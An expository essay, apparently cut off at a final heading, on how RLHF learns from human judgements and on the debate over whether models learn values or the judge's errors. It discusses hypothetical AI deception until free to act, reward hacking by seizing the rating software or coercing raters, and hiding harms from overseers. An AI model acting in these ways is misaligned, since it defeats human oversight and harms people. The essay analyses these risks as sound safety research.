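# Learning human values from human judgements, and what those judgements miss

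## How models are trained on human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which outputs are better. People compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the AI system then learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. Developers use the method for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as clarity or tact. The method began outside language. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives as its primary reference a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between clips of play in Atari games. RLHF became famous at the end of 2022 with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained this way.

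An evaluative judgement is a verdict that something is good, bad or better than an alternative, and the evaluator is the person or system whose verdicts are used in training. Researchers disagree about what a model learns from these judgements. It might learn what people would recognise as valuable if they saw the whole case, or only what they approve of when asked. Some think a model can learn values from examples much as it learns to recognise faces. Others expect it to reproduce the evaluator's verdicts, including those that are wrong because the evaluator missed something. A third view is that a capable model already represents much of what its evaluators cannot see, and that the hard part is getting it to report this.

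### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his mother is 81, lives alone and fell last month, and asks how to persuade her to move into a care home. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one word or fragment at a time, and the model drafts two answers. Answer A is fluent and confident. It breaks the conversation with his mother into five steps and quotes a striking figure for how many people her age fall again within six months. Answer B covers the same points in plainer prose and has no figure. An evaluator with a long queue of such pairs reads both and marks A as better. The developer stores the request, the two answers and the evaluator's choice as one item of comparison data.

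*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human judgements to train InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed. The company hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and gave them written instructions. To save time, it showed them between four and nine answers at once and asked them to rank them. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors worked through some 33,000 requests and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Other people had written the requests, so the contractors had to guess what each user wanted.

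This kind of record is relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the others shown, so all the answers may be wrong, including the chosen one.

Developers then fit a reward model, a model that predicts evaluators' verdicts and can afterwards score answers that no person has read. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number. Nobody supplies the right number. The data contain only choices, so the developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the odds of preferring one item to another depend only on the difference between their scores. If A has score $r_A$ and B has score $r_B$, the probability that an evaluator prefers A is

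$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, the chance that the evaluator prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

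Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss in our example is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the evaluator had chosen B, it would have been $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over many thousands of comparisons. If 100 evaluators saw this pair and 73 chose A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was. We can treat it as a measure of how much better A is only if we also assume that votes become more lopsided as differences in quality grow, which may not be true.

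Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the choices of people who had not supplied the training data. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices they had trained on. The small drop suggests that the models had learned something the contractors shared. But the same company had selected all of these people and given them the same instructions, so the test is little evidence of how well the models would predict anyone else's choices.

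### From a score to a trained model

Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text from the web and train it to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote these answers, and the training set held about 13,000 requests. This produces the starting model, which developers then train further using the reward model.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model receives a request and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 further requests for this stage, with no human labels. People contribute to this stage only through the reward model.

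In the notation of *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the quantity that training tries to maximise is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\,[\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,].$$

Here $x$ is a request from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, assigns probabilities to possible answers, and $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters. The first term is the average score $r(x,y)$ of the model's current answers.

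The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting model gave some answer one time in 1,000 and the new model gives it one time in 10, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. The penalty multiplies this by $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it takes about 0.46 points off that answer's score.

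The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Developers trained it on answers from the starting model or a similar one, so its scores for very different answers are extrapolations. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is pushing a learned score so high that the quality it was meant to measure falls. They also tried a third term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF had made it worse at some standard language tests.

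A little algebra shows how much depends on $\beta$. The probabilities that maximise the objective are proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and A's score is higher by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the best model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the split among evaluators. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gives A 88% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $e^{10}$ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost never gives B, even though about a quarter of the evaluators preferred it. Real training stops short of this maximum but moves towards it. The model produces more of whatever raised the reward model's scores for answers like A, whether that was the five steps, the confident tone or the striking figure.

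Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons measure approval, which the training also aimed to increase. The results on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text, are more telling. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training on human judgements had improved accuracy too, at least where evaluators could check answers against a supplied text.

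### The verdict, the informed judgement and the reflective judgement

In the care-home example she had no such text. The figure in answer A was made up, and she had no particular reason to suspect it. Training might track her verdict or either of two other things. With only two answers to choose from, at least two of these three must favour the same answer, so a third answer is needed for all three to differ. Answer C suggests that the man first find out what his mother wants, rather than giving him a script for persuading anyone. It also lists alarms and changes to the house that might let her stay there safely.

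The verdict she gave is for A. Her informed judgement, the verdict she would give knowing all the relevant facts, is for B, because B does the same job as A without the false figure. She might also learn that the mother badly wants to stay at home and still choose B, since she holds that a good answer does what the user asked. Her reflective judgement is the verdict she would give after informed and unhurried thought about her own standards. She might imagine her own children sending such a request about her, and decide that "do what the user asked" was a sound rule for requests that concern only the user, which this one does not. She would then choose C because her view of what makes an answer good had changed, whereas she moved from A to B because her facts had been corrected.

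The data records only the choice of A. A reward model that scored B above A because the figure is false would be correct, but it would have a higher loss on this item. On many other comparisons, however, the three targets agree, since a garbled or insulting answer loses on any of them. A reward model could therefore predict the choices in such a dataset well while tracking any of the three, and the comparisons that could distinguish them may be rare or mislabelled.

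*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) formally defines something close to the informed judgement. Its "deliberative reward" is the evaluation that the principal, the party the training is supposed to serve, wants a person to apply after taking in all the relevant information. The recorded choice is an imperfect measurement of that evaluation. The definition holds the criterion fixed and varies only what the person has taken in, so it does not cover the step from B to C. That step is also much harder to define precisely, because two careful people could reflect for a long time and still disagree, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on where she started.

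Developers know that the judgements they collect are not quite what they want. During training, OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues write that the company told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". They also say that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

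### What else goes into training now

Human comparisons are now only one of several things used to train language models. Lambert's book, which goes up to November 2026, divides a model's later training into imitation of example answers, the preference training described above, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run tests on code. The training recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, has a long run of checkable problems near the beginning. The last stage combines more of these problems with preference reward models to improve the model for general use.

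AI systems also act as evaluators. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. An AI evaluator needs a standard to apply, and developers often supply it in writing. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices train a reward model as human choices would. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of the principles at length and plays "a crucial role" in the training of Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company's post about the document, Claude uses it to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses.

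Rubrics set a separate standard for each request. In one of Lambert's examples, the request is for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, and the rubric has ten items. Some are easy to check, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and others call for taste, such as whether the language stimulates curiosity. An AI evaluator marks each answer against the rubric, and its marks serve as the reward. Another AI system often writes the rubric.

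*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training signals by what humans must keep supplying. At the lowest level, a person provides a verdict or a correct answer for every training item. At the next level, human criteria are built into a reusable evaluator such as a reward model, a rubric or an AI judge. At higher levels, the reward comes from agreement among a model's own answers, or from events such as a win in a game. Ordinary RLHF spans the two lowest levels, and so does much automatic checking. For example, a mathematics problem with an expert's answer attached belongs at the lowest level, because each new problem needs a new answer from someone. Unlike a preference for one answer over another, however, the expert's answer is a claim that others can prove or refute.

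In the care-home case, an AI evaluator with a search engine might catch the invented figure, and a written principle about third parties might favour C. But a person would still have to choose that principle and decide how much it should weigh against the user's request. AI evaluators also introduce errors, such as a bias towards their own answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI comparisons are less noisy than human ones but more biased.

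AI-written text has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers, but comparisons between answers still come from both humans and AI. Academic experiments find that AI verdicts do about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still pay for human verdicts and treat them as a competitive advantage. NVIDIA has used both in training its Nemotron models. Lambert writes that the exact balance in the newest models is unknown.

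## The case that values can be learned as faces are

The idea that a machine can learn values from examples has become more accepted partly in reply to an older argument that a single gap in a machine's values could ruin the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made that argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He held that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals.

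### One missing component

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the experience that is best by its remaining standards and replays it until the end of time. A second mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. All three minds have most of human value but produce a worthless future. Yudkowsky thought that the loss of more than one value would each be this bad, though not the loss of every value. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he says that losing any one of sympathy, boredom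 and consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would not notice its mistake, because it would have only its own values to judge by, and by those values nothing has gone wrong. He regards human boredom as a product of our particular evolution. He thinks most optimisers would explore just long enough to find a good option and then stick with it.

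When Yudkowsky wrote this, nobody knew how to get human values into a machine. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an essay that defends a version of the learning view, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 account of the difficulty. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom also thought the programmer couldn't wait until the machine could understand what people meant, because he expected such a machine to resist changes to its goals.

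### Why face generators do not forget noses

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, had overtaken this picture. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that Yudkowsky's examples all set one component of value to zero. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But machines that learn to produce faces hardly ever make that mistake. Grace looked at a website of computer-generated portraits and reproduced eight of them without picking the best. Almost none of the faces on the site were obviously deformed, and she mentions none without a nose. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to.

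A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. Grace thinks someone writing down human values from memory makes the same kind of mistake if they leave out boredom. A system that learns from photographs doesn't rely on a list that could be missing an item. Nearly every photograph shows a nose, so a generator that left noses out would be wrong about nearly every example, and training would correct it. The errors that remain after training should be small, such as a slightly misshapen ear.

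A toy calculation shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose a future divides its resources between pleasure and variety, with a share $x$ for pleasure and $1-x$ for variety, and its true value is $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$. The best split is half and half. An AI that has learned both components but weighs them slightly wrongly might maximise $x^{0.55}(1-x)^{0.45}$. It would choose a split of 55 to 45, which achieves 99.5% of the best possible value. An AI that has dropped variety altogether would give everything to pleasure, and the true value would be zero. In this example, value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says when a component is missing, but small errors in the weights reduce it very little. The 99.5% result assumes that the AI has found all the components, and the two sides disagree about whether training achieves that.

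Grace writes $d$ for the distance between the values that developers train towards and the values that the AI ends up with. She knows of two things that increase it. One is having a finite number of examples, which more data helps with. The other is that training might accidentally produce a system with quite different goals, which understands its situation and pretends to have the right goals until it is free to act. Grace accepts that $d$ could then be very large, so her argument applies only if training avoids this. In that case, she thinks $d$ may well be very small. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, and developers could probably make machine training more accurate than human learning. Grace writes that if an AI learned her values as well as AI has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

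This argument depends largely on the errors being small everywhere, since the average error can be tiny even when a system gets a few kinds of case badly wrong. Soares, whose wider reply comes below, also objected that the image a system rates as most face-like does not look human. That objection applies to optimising hard against a learned standard, which a generator that produces typical faces does not do.

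### How close is close enough

Grace also argues that $d$ need not be zero. People would probably still disagree about values however long they reflected, so "human values" covers a region, not a single point. If an AI's values fall inside that region, a future it controls should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other human. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values differ slightly from your present ones could have the values you would hold after more thought.

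She allows that if you expected to get some share of the future, and a future run by your values would be vastly better than one run by another person's, then losing your share to an AI with merely human-like values would still be a great loss. But in that case, she says, you should worry about more general problems than AI.

So even if nobody can align an AI perfectly, disaster does not necessarily follow. That depends on how close training can get to human values and how close it has to get, and Grace says nobody knows how close it has to get. She adds, as minor evidence, that she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy than it should, but neither sounds catastrophic.

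I find the argument from human disagreement less secure than the argument about noses.

People differ only in ways that human biology and upbringing produce, but an AI could differ from us by the same amount in a way that no two people differ from each other. We can use Grace's region to judge how much disagreement of the human kind is tolerable, but we would need another reason to expect an AI's errors to be of that kind.

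### GPT-4 as a measure of good outcomes

Grace argued from an analogy with faces. A year later, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued from a system already in use, GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he said that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, at least when they were described in text. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what the user meant, even where the literal words of an instruction allowed something else.

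Barnett contrasted this with stories that MIRI researchers had told about how hard it is to state a goal. In one of Yudkowsky's, you wish for your mother to be far from the centre of a burning building but don't specify that you want her alive and unhurt, and the wish comes true in a way that disregards her safety. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect systems like GPT-4 to fail dramatically at such tasks, and he offered to bet against anyone who thought that near-future AI systems would be much worse than people at telling good outcomes from bad.

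Barnett's claim was about value specification, producing an explicit function that gives the value of any outcome. A system that understands values internally is not enough, because it might give deceptive answers about them or none. Developers could use an explicit function in another program, for example by describing an outcome to a language model, asking how good it is, and using the answer as a reward. AI evaluators that mark answers against written principles now work in much the same way. Barnett did not say that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was easy. He expected further trouble if something optimised a human-level function to the extreme, and thought people would still need ways to oversee systems more capable than themselves.

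One critic answered that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up what is good. That program would not get anyone far with alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody can phone strangers millions of times during a training run. But it shows that a source of good verdicts is useful only if there is a way to make another system act on them.

Later in 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a bolder claim in the essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which Byrnes (2023) calls much too low in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose argue, in part, that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions. As developers build more capable systems, they should therefore get an aligned one long before they get one that could destroy civilisation.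 If that is right, Bostrom's worry about a machine that understands people too late to be corrected does not arise.

### Knowing and caring

Soares (2023) replied to Pope and Belrose within days in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, though he admitted he had only skimmed their essay. He said they had conflated two claims. The first, that an AI will be able to work out what humans want, was "never under dispute". The second is that the AI will care what humans want. Soares thinks this is false by default, and that making it true is the hard part.

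"Learning human values" can mean coming to understand them or coming to have them, and the care-home example shows the difference. When asked, a language model might correctly identify the invented figure in answer A and rate answer B as better. It might still write answer A for the next user, because training rewarded answers like A. Its ability to judge the answers would then have no effect on what it wrote.

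Soares's favourite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it gave them desires that helped them do so in the conditions of the time. Modern people understand this process well enough, yet they use birth control and eat ice cream because they want things other than more descendants, not because they misjudge how to have them. Soares expects an AI's motives to match human wishes in the situations that training covers, but to diverge from them when the system becomes more capable and has new options.

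Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay, which was about how easily a system comes to base decisions on values, not just how easily it comes to know them. He also rejected the comparison between evolution and machine training, arguing that the two differ in the details that explain how people turned out. Another participant pointed out that the essay's examples were of systems judging actions morally or grasping a moral rule. These examples show knowledge of values, and they support Pope's claim about decisions only if a concept that a system learns early and uses often is also likely to shape what it does.

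It is not obvious what would count as evidence that a model cares about people. One of Soares's readers compared a language model to a stranger who helps you when you are in trouble. You would take the help as some evidence that the stranger cares, without needing a brain scan, and models do help their users. Soares seems to find this unpersuasive because good behaviour now may not last as a system becomes more capable. He says that if someone bred squirrels to reproduce, and they did, nobody should conclude that smarter squirrels would never invent birth control. The squirrels would reproduce for now whether or not they valued reproduction itself. Good behaviour in new situations would be better evidence, particularly where misbehaving would benefit the model, but no developer can safely stage the situations that worry Soares most.

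### What MIRI had said, and what it meant by values

Soares, Yudkowsky and Bensinger, a colleague of theirs at MIRI, gave Barnett much the same answer. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which things people would approve of, and that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. Barnett replied that he had never accused them of thinking otherwise. He had said they expected two difficulties, specifying a good objective and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier than they had suggested. Bensinger accepted the clarification but did not think MIRI had ever considered a function that specifies a good objective an important part of the problem.

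The story of the broom supports Barnett, because it is about a badly stated goal. But Soares can point to the summary of his own paper on value learning, which warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". They still disagree about how much of the problem lies in choosing a goal. Barnett thinks that a good function for scoring outcomes, and a way of making an AI pursue it, would come close to producing an aligned AI of roughly human ability. Soares thinks that choosing something worth optimising is less than a fifth of the whole problem.

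Barnett and Yudkowsky also meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the standards you find by asking people what they think of various outcomes, which are close to an ordinary person's informed judgement. Yudkowsky's target is what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for much longer. That takes reflective judgement far beyond what anyone has actually done. A model could match ordinary people on nearly every question they can answer today and still have no reliable way to reach Yudkowsky's target.

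Soares was unmoved by GPT-4's common sense, such as knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He said the hard part had always been singling out concepts that remain good when a very powerful system pursues them. He did not think ordinary people could do this directly either, but he thought careful people might do it indirectly, by pointing the AI at the outcome of their own future deliberation. He thought pointing it at a language model's imitation of human deliberation would be worse, because small flaws in the imitation could grow into large differences in the conclusions. He proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with the idea of pointing them at human deliberation. He did not expect the next generation of models to pass this test.

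Barnett thought this standard was unreasonably high. In the story about the burning building, the missing information was in the head of the person making the wish, so an ordinary person's judgement would have been enough. He was thinking of AI systems that carry out limited tasks, and for those his argument is the stronger one, because a system that books travel or writes software does not need a theory of what humanity would want after a thousand years of thought. Ordinary judgement looks much less adequate for a system that would shape the whole future without further correction.

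### Newer versions of the argument

In November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built on this difference in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when a system optimises very hard for long-term outcomes, but denies that anyone needs to build such a system. He argues that an AI that follows instructions safely can have imperfect and even rather alien motives, provided they lead it to refuse harmful actions in the situations it actually meets. He compares it to a program that sorts pictures of cats, which can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every picture.

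Carlsmith also answers the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from the human text it learns to predict. He grants that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks a concept learned early is more likely to become one of the model's motives. He also complains that some pessimists treat each episode of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, while learning nothing from the many cases in which models behave well in unfamiliar situations. Even so, he suspects that the motives of current systems would look quite alien if we understood them, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people.

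*Alignment is proven tractable* similarly distinguishes a problem that people can work on from one they have solved. It focuses on the progress made with InstructGPT and Constitutional AI, which let developers convey what they want through examples or written principles. In one small example of how well models now grasp the spirit of a request, a hypothetical child asks where to find the farm their dog went to, and the model tells the child to ask their parents. The essay also describes alignment in current models as brittle, since users can get round it with deliberate tricks and it sometimes fails without them. Most models also start afresh after a short while, so they have had to keep their values stable only for brief periods.

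Some recent writers trace good behaviour to the text that models learn from before any human judges their answers. According to Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, this first stage of training already gives a model a disposition towards human norms, and later training selects from what is there. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), from the group Geodesic Research, reports an experiment that varied how much text about AI systems models saw during the first stage. Ordinary writing about AI, which includes fiction and technical papers about deceptive systems, made the models score worse on tests of alignment. Adding more text in which AI behaves well made them score better, and the improvement survived later training. So the early text affects how models behave as well as what they know, which Soares's distinction would not lead one to assume. It can also make them behave worse, so a model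 that learns from human writing does not automatically pick up the better part of it.

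## The case that the model learns the judge instead

A model can have the concept of human value and still learn something else from people's verdicts. A verdict depends on what the judge noticed, believed and happened to like, as well as on how good the thing being judged is. If training rewards a system for matching verdicts, the system does best by matching all of these influences, including the judge's mistakes. Several arguments start from this observation, and some could be wrong while others are right. Some assume a system that searches hard for whatever scores highest, while others apply even to a reward model that only predicts verdicts. Some are much weaker if somebody can tell the evaluators what they missed.

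### Mistakes that follow a rule

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. In item 20, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The model that best predicts their ratings must therefore predict the errors too, so it will give high scores to the cases that people wrongly like.

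Random errors do much less harm than regular ones. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. In the care-home example, suppose answers A and B differ only in A's invented figure. If the evaluators all know that the figure is false, but 27% of them press the wrong button, B still gets 73% of the votes. The best-fitting reward model then scores B higher than A by 1. The mistakes narrow the gap between the answers but don't reverse their order.

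Now suppose that the evaluators like precise figures and cannot check this one, so A gets 73% of the votes. A reward model that puts A ahead by 1 has an average loss of about 0.58. One that correctly puts B ahead by 1 has a loss of about 1.04, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by scoring the two answers equally. Hiring more evaluators with the same habit would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

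This argument is about which model fits the data, so it holds even if nobody trains a system to get high scores from the reward model. It also affects how we should interpret the InstructGPT test on unfamiliar contractors, because the contractors could have shared a mistake as easily as a standard.

Better information would correct some of these errors but not all. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a dialogue about item 20, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of a day at a theme park where queues took up 95% of his time but perhaps 30% of his memory of it. A rating he gave the next day would understate the queues, even though he had stood in them. One reader of the dialogue suggested asking people how much they would spend to save a single child from leukaemia. Most would say that no cost is too high, but no one should teach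 a machine to act on that answer. More facts would correct the verdict on the invented figure, whereas the leukaemia answer would change only if people thought harder about their own standards. In that case, the informed judgement is wrong by the standard of the reflective one.

### From learning the errors to acting on them

Item 20 ends with a much stronger claim, that perfectly learning and perfectly maximising what human operators reward "kills them". Wentworth points out that this needs a further premise, that the AI ends up optimising hard for the labels it was trained on. Item 20 alone does not rule out that somebody could train an AI on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, ask it for more of the happy ones, and get them.

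Wentworth expects an AI trained on human ratings to pursue the ratings themselves. He imagines an AI with separate concepts of human happiness and of the process that produces the ratings. Whenever the two favour different actions during training, the AI gets more reward by following the ratings, so training favours the ratings as the AI's goal. Once deployed, the AI has far more ways to pursue that goal. It might lock the raters into mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button, or take over the rating software and fill the database with approvals.

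Eli Tyre, the other participant in the dialogue, objected that raters would penalise anything like the suits, including in simulated tests. Wentworth replied that an AI with an accurate picture of its own training would avoid the suits in a simulation because the real raters outside it would mark the action down. By the same reasoning, it would put the real raters in suits if it later had the chance, even if it had never planned to deceive anyone.

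Tyre then noticed that his hope depended on the AI generalising by just the right amount. It has to get from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to something like respect for people's bodies, or it will be dangerous in every situation that training left out. But it must not go further, to "do whatever this rating process approves of", which fits the data even better. He thought simple motives might form early, before the AI had a detailed picture of its raters, and then survive. By the end he more or less accepted Wentworth's argument, though GPT-4 had made him trust such predictions less. GPT-4 was quite general, and he guessed that it worked more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb than a planner with a goal.

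That reservation seems right. A reward model will learn regular errors whatever kind of system it is later used to train. But the cases of the suits and the database require a system that plans towards high scores, and experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such systems.

### Caring about what nobody sees

In another item of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that guarantees safety, because a dangerous world can lie behind any picture. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) described a related difficulty two years earlier. In its example, an AI shows you pictures from two possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. You would much prefer the other world, but the pictures don't show the difference, so you rank the two about equally. If the AI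 also shows you a third world, with mass graves on a news broadcast, and you rank that one low, it may conclude that you object to genocides only when they reach the news.

A record of your choices can miss what you care about even if you make no mistake of taste or reasoning, because people care about latent variables, which they infer and do not observe. When you see a smile and infer that someone is happy, you care about the happiness, so a fixed grin would not satisfy you. You may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a good life somewhere, although you will never find out. You may also care about people whom none of your choices will ever affect, and no record of your choices, however long, could reveal that.

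A system that only filters worlds by your rankings would still do some good. Suppose that 10 worlds in every 100 contain a genocide, and that the pictures reveal half of them. If the AI discards the worlds that look bad, 5 of the remaining 95 contain a genocide, all of them hidden, so the rate has fallen from 10% to about 5%. The outcome becomes worse than having no filter when the AI can act on the world, looks for easy ways to raise its score, and finds it easier to keep killings out of the news than to prevent them.

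Wentworth considers having people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. People would then need an accurate understanding of the world to work out the consequences themselves, and some actions might not fit into their understanding at all. For example, a premodern thinker asked about genetic engineering would hardly have known what the question meant.

Wentworth also uses ghosts to illustrate a conceptual difficulty. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants more than to believe that they are. But if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI serving this person should do. Plans based on the person's picture of the world would rest on things that do not exist, while the AI's own more accurate picture contains nothing for the wish to be about.

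Even the informed judgement does not settle this case, because someone who learns that there are no ghosts still has to work out what to want instead. Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the problem's name, replied that researchers should not impose a general rule for translating one picture of the world into another. People often discover that something they cared about is not real, and they have ways of revising their wishes in response. Demski thinks that an AI should learn which of these ways people endorse on reflection. This part of the problem is about what the right target would be, so it does not depend on how hard a system searches.

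### The concept that fits best

A few months before, in *Alignment By Default* (unrelated to the Cosmos Institute's piece of nearly the same name), Wentworth had looked for a way learning from flawed data might succeed. Networks trained only to predict often end up with a simple internal representation of trees without being taught what a tree is. He thought there was about a 70% chance that they would represent human values in a similarly simple way. Developers could then train such a network further on a modest amount of data about what people want. The data would be flawed, but the network could score well just by using the concept of human values it already had.

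Unfortunately, the data also fit the process that produced them. If they consist of what people say, a network that predicts people well will have a concept of what people say they value, and probably a separate one for each of several groups. Any of these may fit the data better than the concept of what people actually value. Wentworth's hopeful outcome therefore needs data good enough to pick out human values, but so noisy that training never leads the network to the better fit it could get by modelling the people who supplied them. He wrote that this window "may not even exist". He put the chance of success at 10–20% if the network has the right concept, and at about 10% overall.

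More data and a more capable learner can make things worse here, because they help the learner distinguish the judge's verdict from the value the judge was trying to assess. In Grace's argument about faces, both were reasons for optimism.

Byrnes, reviewing the essay, argued that a few labels might be enough to pick out an obvious concept. If a stranger who does not speak your language points at two power outlets in turn, you will assume they mean power outlets, not places to avoid using a screwdriver. He doubted that "human values" is such an obvious concept. If the phrase means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, he could look at ten examples and not recognise the concept. If it means what people mean when they use the words, a model can learn it from text, but he called the result a mess of contradictions and would not want to live with an AI that maximised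 it. Wentworth largely agreed. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural concepts, but much less confident that values themselves are.

This argument also doesn't depend on a search for high scores, because it concerns which concept training selects. But training can favour one concept over the other only on examples where the two would rank the answers differently. If evaluators learn that the figure in answer A is invented, that comparison no longer trains the model towards the judge's opinion rather than the truth. Well-informed evaluators therefore widen Wentworth's window, though they cannot remove disagreements caused by bias or carelessness.

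### Two ways for an error to be small

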